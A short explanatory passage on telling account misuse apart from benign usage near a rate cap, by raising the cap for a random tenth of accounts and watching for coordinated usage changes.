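Some signs of misuse also have innocent explanations. Accounts that stay just below a cap may belong to an attacker, or to customers whose software slows down as it approaches the limit. Raising the cap for a random tenth of the accounts can help tell them apart. Customers with more work to do will use the extra allowance for the same kinds of task, while an attacker's accounts will often change their usage at the same time, including those whose cap stayed the same.
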